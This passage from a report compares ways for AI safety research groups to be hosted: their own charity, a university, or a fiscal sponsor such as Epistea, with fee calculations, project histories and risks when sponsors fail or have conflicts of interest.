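| Hiring and spending | The founders and their board decide | University pay scales and purchasing rules apply | The group proposes and the sponsor approves |
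| Access to donors | Limited until funders accept the new entity | Good, since most large funders can pay a university | As good as the sponsor's own legal status |

### Founding a charity

Registering a legal entity can take as little as two weeks with professional help, but gaining access to American donors takes longer. A new US charity that expects to receive no more than $50,000 a year can file a short application for tax exemption and may get an answer within a few months. A group with a $400,000 grant has to file the full application.

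A group in Prague could found its own association, like Epistea. In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) named FABRIC Labs, z.s. as the receiving charity for FABRIC, an educational organisation, so Epistea isn't the only Czech association that can receive Jaan Tallinn's money. But a new association has no past accounts to show a US funder, which could make its first US grant the hardest to get.

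The founders of a charity can set salaries, sign leases and move quickly, but somebody also has to run payroll, file returns and keep the board functioning. Those duties continue when the grants stop, so a charity is a poor fit for a one-year project.

### Using a university

Researchers who already have university jobs may not need a new entity. SFF's 2026 recommendations include laboratories at Cornell and the Technical University of Munich, with the universities as the receiving charities. A university also provides students, colleagues and an established payroll.

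The drawback of a university host is slow or rigid administration. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a US charity, helps university groups that work on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Its services are free to these groups because donors cover the cost, according to EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, described BERI's support as difficult or impossible to get through normal university channels, in a grant description reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — University Collaboration Program*.

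In January 2022, BERI asked 58 people at its 14 university collaborations what difference its help had made. The 28 who replied estimated that 35 percent of the projects BERI had helped would not have happened otherwise, and that another 54 percent would have gone ahead more slowly or taken more of the researchers' time. These figures probably overstate BERI's effect, since it mostly surveyed people it had helped recently and fewer than half replied. They still suggest that many groups need more practical support than their university provides.

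Some groups therefore use both a university and a sponsor. The Existential Risk Laboratory at the University of Chicago runs a summer research fellowship. Longterm Wiki's *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2025)* records two grants for the fellowship, totaling $380,800, to the university and BERI. SFF named the university as the laboratory's receiving charity in 2023 and BERI in 2026. ACS has a similar arrangement, in which its leaders are affiliated with a university and a separate body handles its grants.

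### Using a sponsor

Getting a sponsor can be nearly as quick as registering an entity, and the group can use the sponsor's existing legal status. Convergence Analysis' *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research* promises an answer within two weeks of an introductory call. But the organization accepts only projects that will spend at least $100,000 a year, start within six months and have strong funding prospects, so two researchers with a $30,000 grant would not qualify.

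A sponsored group gives up some control. Northeastern University School of Law notes that some sponsors closely oversee a project's activities and restrict its spending, while others leave more to the project. At the stricter end, Superbloom (2026), a design non-profit, has complete control over projects under its comprehensive model. It also owns the intellectual property they create unless the parties agree otherwise in writing. A research group should settle who will own its code before writing any that it may want to keep when it leaves.

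### A worked example

Suppose a group in Prague receives $400,000. The calculation below is only an illustration, because Epistea publishes no fee rate. In its forum profile, Epistea refers interested projects to an inquiry form.

Comparable sponsors are more open about their fees. Ashgro charges 5 to 10 percent, depending on a project's size, complexity and number of employees, which would be $20,000 to $40,000 on this $400,000 grant. Convergence Analysis charges about 7 percent of what a project spends. If that fee came out of the grant, the group would pay about $26,200 and have about $373,800 to spend. BERI offers free services, and it does not appear to publish a rate for the projects it sponsors outside universities.

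Sponsors outside AI safety can charge more. Educopia's *Fiscal Sponsorship* lists a rate of 15 percent of revenue for comprehensive sponsorship of projects that join after June 2026, which would be $60,000 on revenue of $400,000.

If the group did the work itself, it might hire a half-time administrator at roughly the average Czech wage. At an assumed full-time salary of $30,000 a year, half-time pay would be $15,000, and employer contributions of about a third would bring that to $20,000. An outside accountant at an assumed $500 a month would add $6,000, for a total of $26,000 a year.

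| | If the grant lasts one year | If the grant lasts two years |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor charging 5 percent of revenue | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Sponsor charging 7 percent of revenue | $28,000 | $28,000 |
| Sponsor charging 10 percent of revenue | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Own administrator and accountant | $26,000 | $52,000 |

A sponsor's fee depends on the size of the grant, while the cost of staff depends on how long they work. At a 7 percent fee, a sponsor is cheaper than staff for a group with a budget below about $370,000 a year. The threshold is $260,000 at 10 percent and $520,000 at 5 percent. It would be higher in San Francisco, where an administrator costs far more.

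By this measure, ACS may now be too large for a sponsor to make financial sense. A 7 percent fee on its standard recommendations for 2026 would be about $95,000, enough to pay two full-time administrators and the accountant for a year in Prague. ACS may pay a lower rate, since some sponsors charge large projects less. Open Collective Foundation's *Get your initiative up and running today*, for example, listed fees of 8 percent for projects raising up to $500,000, 6 percent up to $1 million and 4 percent above that.

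The comparison omits some drawbacks of both options. A half-time administrator may know nothing about paying a researcher abroad, and nobody covers for them when they are ill. A sponsored group still has some work and expenses of its own. Convergence Analysis leaves fundraising, recruitment and management to the project, and Superbloom bills projects directly for anything beyond its standard services. If a researcher earning $80,000 a year spends a tenth of their time on receipts and reports, that costs another $8,000 in salary.

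### What happened to Epistea's other projects

A common argument for sponsorship is that it lets a project start quickly and become independent later. Anti Entropy, a US charity, built a programme around this idea. According to *Announcing SparkWell*, the programme charges 7 percent and prepares each project to become a separate entity within 6, 12 or 24 months. Four of the six projects it named were on the 24-month track, so Anti Entropy expected most of them to need more than a year to become independent, even with this preparation.

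Epistea has announced no such timetable, but SFF's list shows where some of its projects went. The table leaves out ACS.

| Project | SFF recommendation through Epistea, z.s. | Later entries in SFF's list |
|---|---|---|
| PIBBSS | $186,000 in 2023 | Its own charity in 2025 and 2026 |
| AI Futures Project | $505,000 in 2024 | Its own charity in 2025 and 2026 |
| Sentinel | $131,000 in 2024 | No further grant, but Sentinel Research received one for another project in 2025 |
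| Simplex | $74,000 in 2024 | $647,000 in 2026, again through Epistea |
| Live Theory | $58,000 and a $70,000 matching pledge in 2025 | None in 2026 |
| Amplifying AI Safety | $30,000 in 2025 | None in 2026 |
| Groundless Alignment | $16,000 in 2026 | Too recent |
| Petr Salaba | $26,000 in 2026 | Too recent |

PIBBSS and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, fit the argument well. In 2025, SFF recommended $1,535,000 and a $500,000 matching pledge for the AI Futures Project, four times its 2024 total. Sentinel may be a third case, if Sentinel Research is the same organisation. Live Theory and Amplifying AI Safety may have ended, changed their names or found other funders.

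Some groups evidently treat a sponsor as a permanent home. Simplex kept the same receiving charity while its recommended funding grew almost ninefold, and ACS has used an Epistea body since 2022. Among groups with other sponsors, some have left and others have stayed. Timaeus, an AI safety research group, moved from Ashgro to its own company, and the training programme MATS moved from BERI to its own charity. AI Impacts, however, first received SFF money through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2019 and still did in 2026.

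ILIAD, a conference on the theory of AI alignment, moved from Epistea to another sponsor. Open Philanthropy listed a $200,000 grant to Epistea for the 2025 conference and later raised it to $326,630. In 2026, SFF recommended $20,000 and a $159,000 matching pledge for ILIAD, but this time the recipient was PIBBSS's charity, Principles of Intelligence, a former Epistea project.

There is good evidence that sponsored projects can leave their sponsor, but only weak evidence that most do. The evidence on whether Epistea changed the outcome is weaker still, since the AI Futures Project might have found another sponsor within weeks. Epistea may be more willing than other sponsors to take very small projects. Groundless Alignment, Petr Salaba and Amplifying AI Safety would all have fallen below Convergence Analysis's minimum if the SFF money was all they had.

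### A sponsor's own finances

Small projects earn a sponsor little. A 7 percent fee on Groundless Alignment's $16,000 would bring Epistea $1,120, which might not cover the cost of drafting an agreement and keeping the accounts. Large projects probably subsidise small ones, but they can also most easily afford to leave.

In 2024, SFF recommended $774,000 for projects hosted by Epistea, including ACS. A 7 percent fee on that would be about $54,000. Of this, $35,000 would come from the AI Futures Project, which had its own charity by the next round. Fees on this scale could not support the four full-time staff Epistea had in 2023, though it also had income from other funders' grants and its own projects.

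Epistea called its lack of institutional funding "not ideal" that year. In the second half of 2023, SFF recommended $189,000 for Epistea's general support, about three and a half times the hypothetical fee income for 2024. SFF's list shows no further general support for Epistea through 2026. Another funder may have provided some, and Epistea may have cut its costs. A project considering Epistea as its sponsor should ask how many months Epistea could operate without new grants.

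A sponsor with too little money may start spending its projects' money. The Federation of Neighborhood Centers, a Philadelphia charity that sponsored about 50 groups, did this for years before its sponsorship programme collapsed in 2025. According to Thaddeus Squire, whose organisation was helping with the wind-down, the federation used one group's money to pay for another and did not put it back (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The federation's new chief executive blamed a management lapse and denied embezzlement. According to WHYY's *‘We have to save ourselves’*, the federation lost more than $400,000. A career programme called Ones Up closed, and other groups had to raise the missing money again.

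Nothing suggests that Epistea has done anything similar. But projects at any sponsor can protect themselves by asking for annual accounts and a separate bank account for restricted grants. An online balance like the one Ashgro provides helps with budgeting, but it doesn't prove that the cash is in the bank.

### When a sponsor closes

Open Collective Foundation, a US sponsor, closed in a more orderly way. In February 2024, it told more than 600 projects that it would dissolve at the end of the year. Strode (2024) explained in *ANNOUNCEMENT* that the foundation had tripled in size during the pandemic without building the systems to support that growth, and could not afford to fix the problem. One of its projects was The Unjournal, which organises public reviews of research. SFF had recommended $565,000 for The Unjournal in 2023.

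Open Collective, the company that makes the software the foundation used, published the deadlines. Projects could accept donations for another 16 days, until 15 March. They could have employees until 30 June and had to spend or transfer their money by 30 September. A research group with salaried staff would therefore have had four months to find them a new employer, even if it had enough money to pay them for years.

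The projects could join another sponsor, give their money to another charity, become independent or close. Not every sponsor was suitable. Open Collective suggested its European affiliate, which has a status equivalent to that of a US charity but mainly supports open-source, artistic, cultural and solidarity projects. Open Collective also warned that a US charity may not be free to transfer money to a non-profit of another type. *An update from Open Collective Foundation's Board of Directors* (Acuay and Westdijk, 2024) reported that by October many projects had found a new sponsor or founded a charity, and many others had shut down.

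The summer school could probably survive the loss of Epistea, since it has changed its grant recipient between editions before. ACS would find it harder because it has employees in the middle of contracts. If Epistea US has its own board and bank account, it could offer some protection against trouble at the Czech association, but less if the same few people run both organizations.

A good sponsorship agreement sets out how the project can leave, including the notice period and who will take over the money, contracts, staff and intellectual property. A group can also split its funds between two organizations, though it must then follow two sets of rules.

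### Delays, liability and conflicts of interest

A sponsor can cause trouble even while it is still operating. KQED reported that an arts project in Oakland had accused its sponsor, the Marcus Foster Education Institute, of misappropriating its budget. The project's staff had gone without pay since August and without health insurance since September. Even an honest sponsor can pay late if one person approves every invoice or a bank queries a foreign transfer. Agreeing on payment deadlines and drawing money for salaries well before payday both help.

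A comprehensive sponsor is liable for its projects, which protects the researchers from many debts and claims. But a lawsuit over an accident at one project's event could use up the money that supports the others, so sponsors tend to be cautious about travel, hiring and events. Insurance reduces the risk. A project with its own legal entity can also keep its contracts separate, though it then needs its own administrator.

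Kulveit, a founder of Epistea, also leads ACS and helps to organise the summer school. A sponsor sometimes has to refuse an expense, and its staff may find that harder when a founder makes the request. If cash is short, other projects might worry that ACS will be paid first.

The overlap also has benefits, since Epistea understood what ACS and the school needed and Kulveit had reason to care whether Epistea did the work well. If Kotíková still leads Epistea, someone other than Kulveit can approve ACS's spending. It is unclear whether Kulveit still holds a formal position there. A funder could ask Epistea for its conflict-of-interest policy and the names of those who can authorise payments to ACS.
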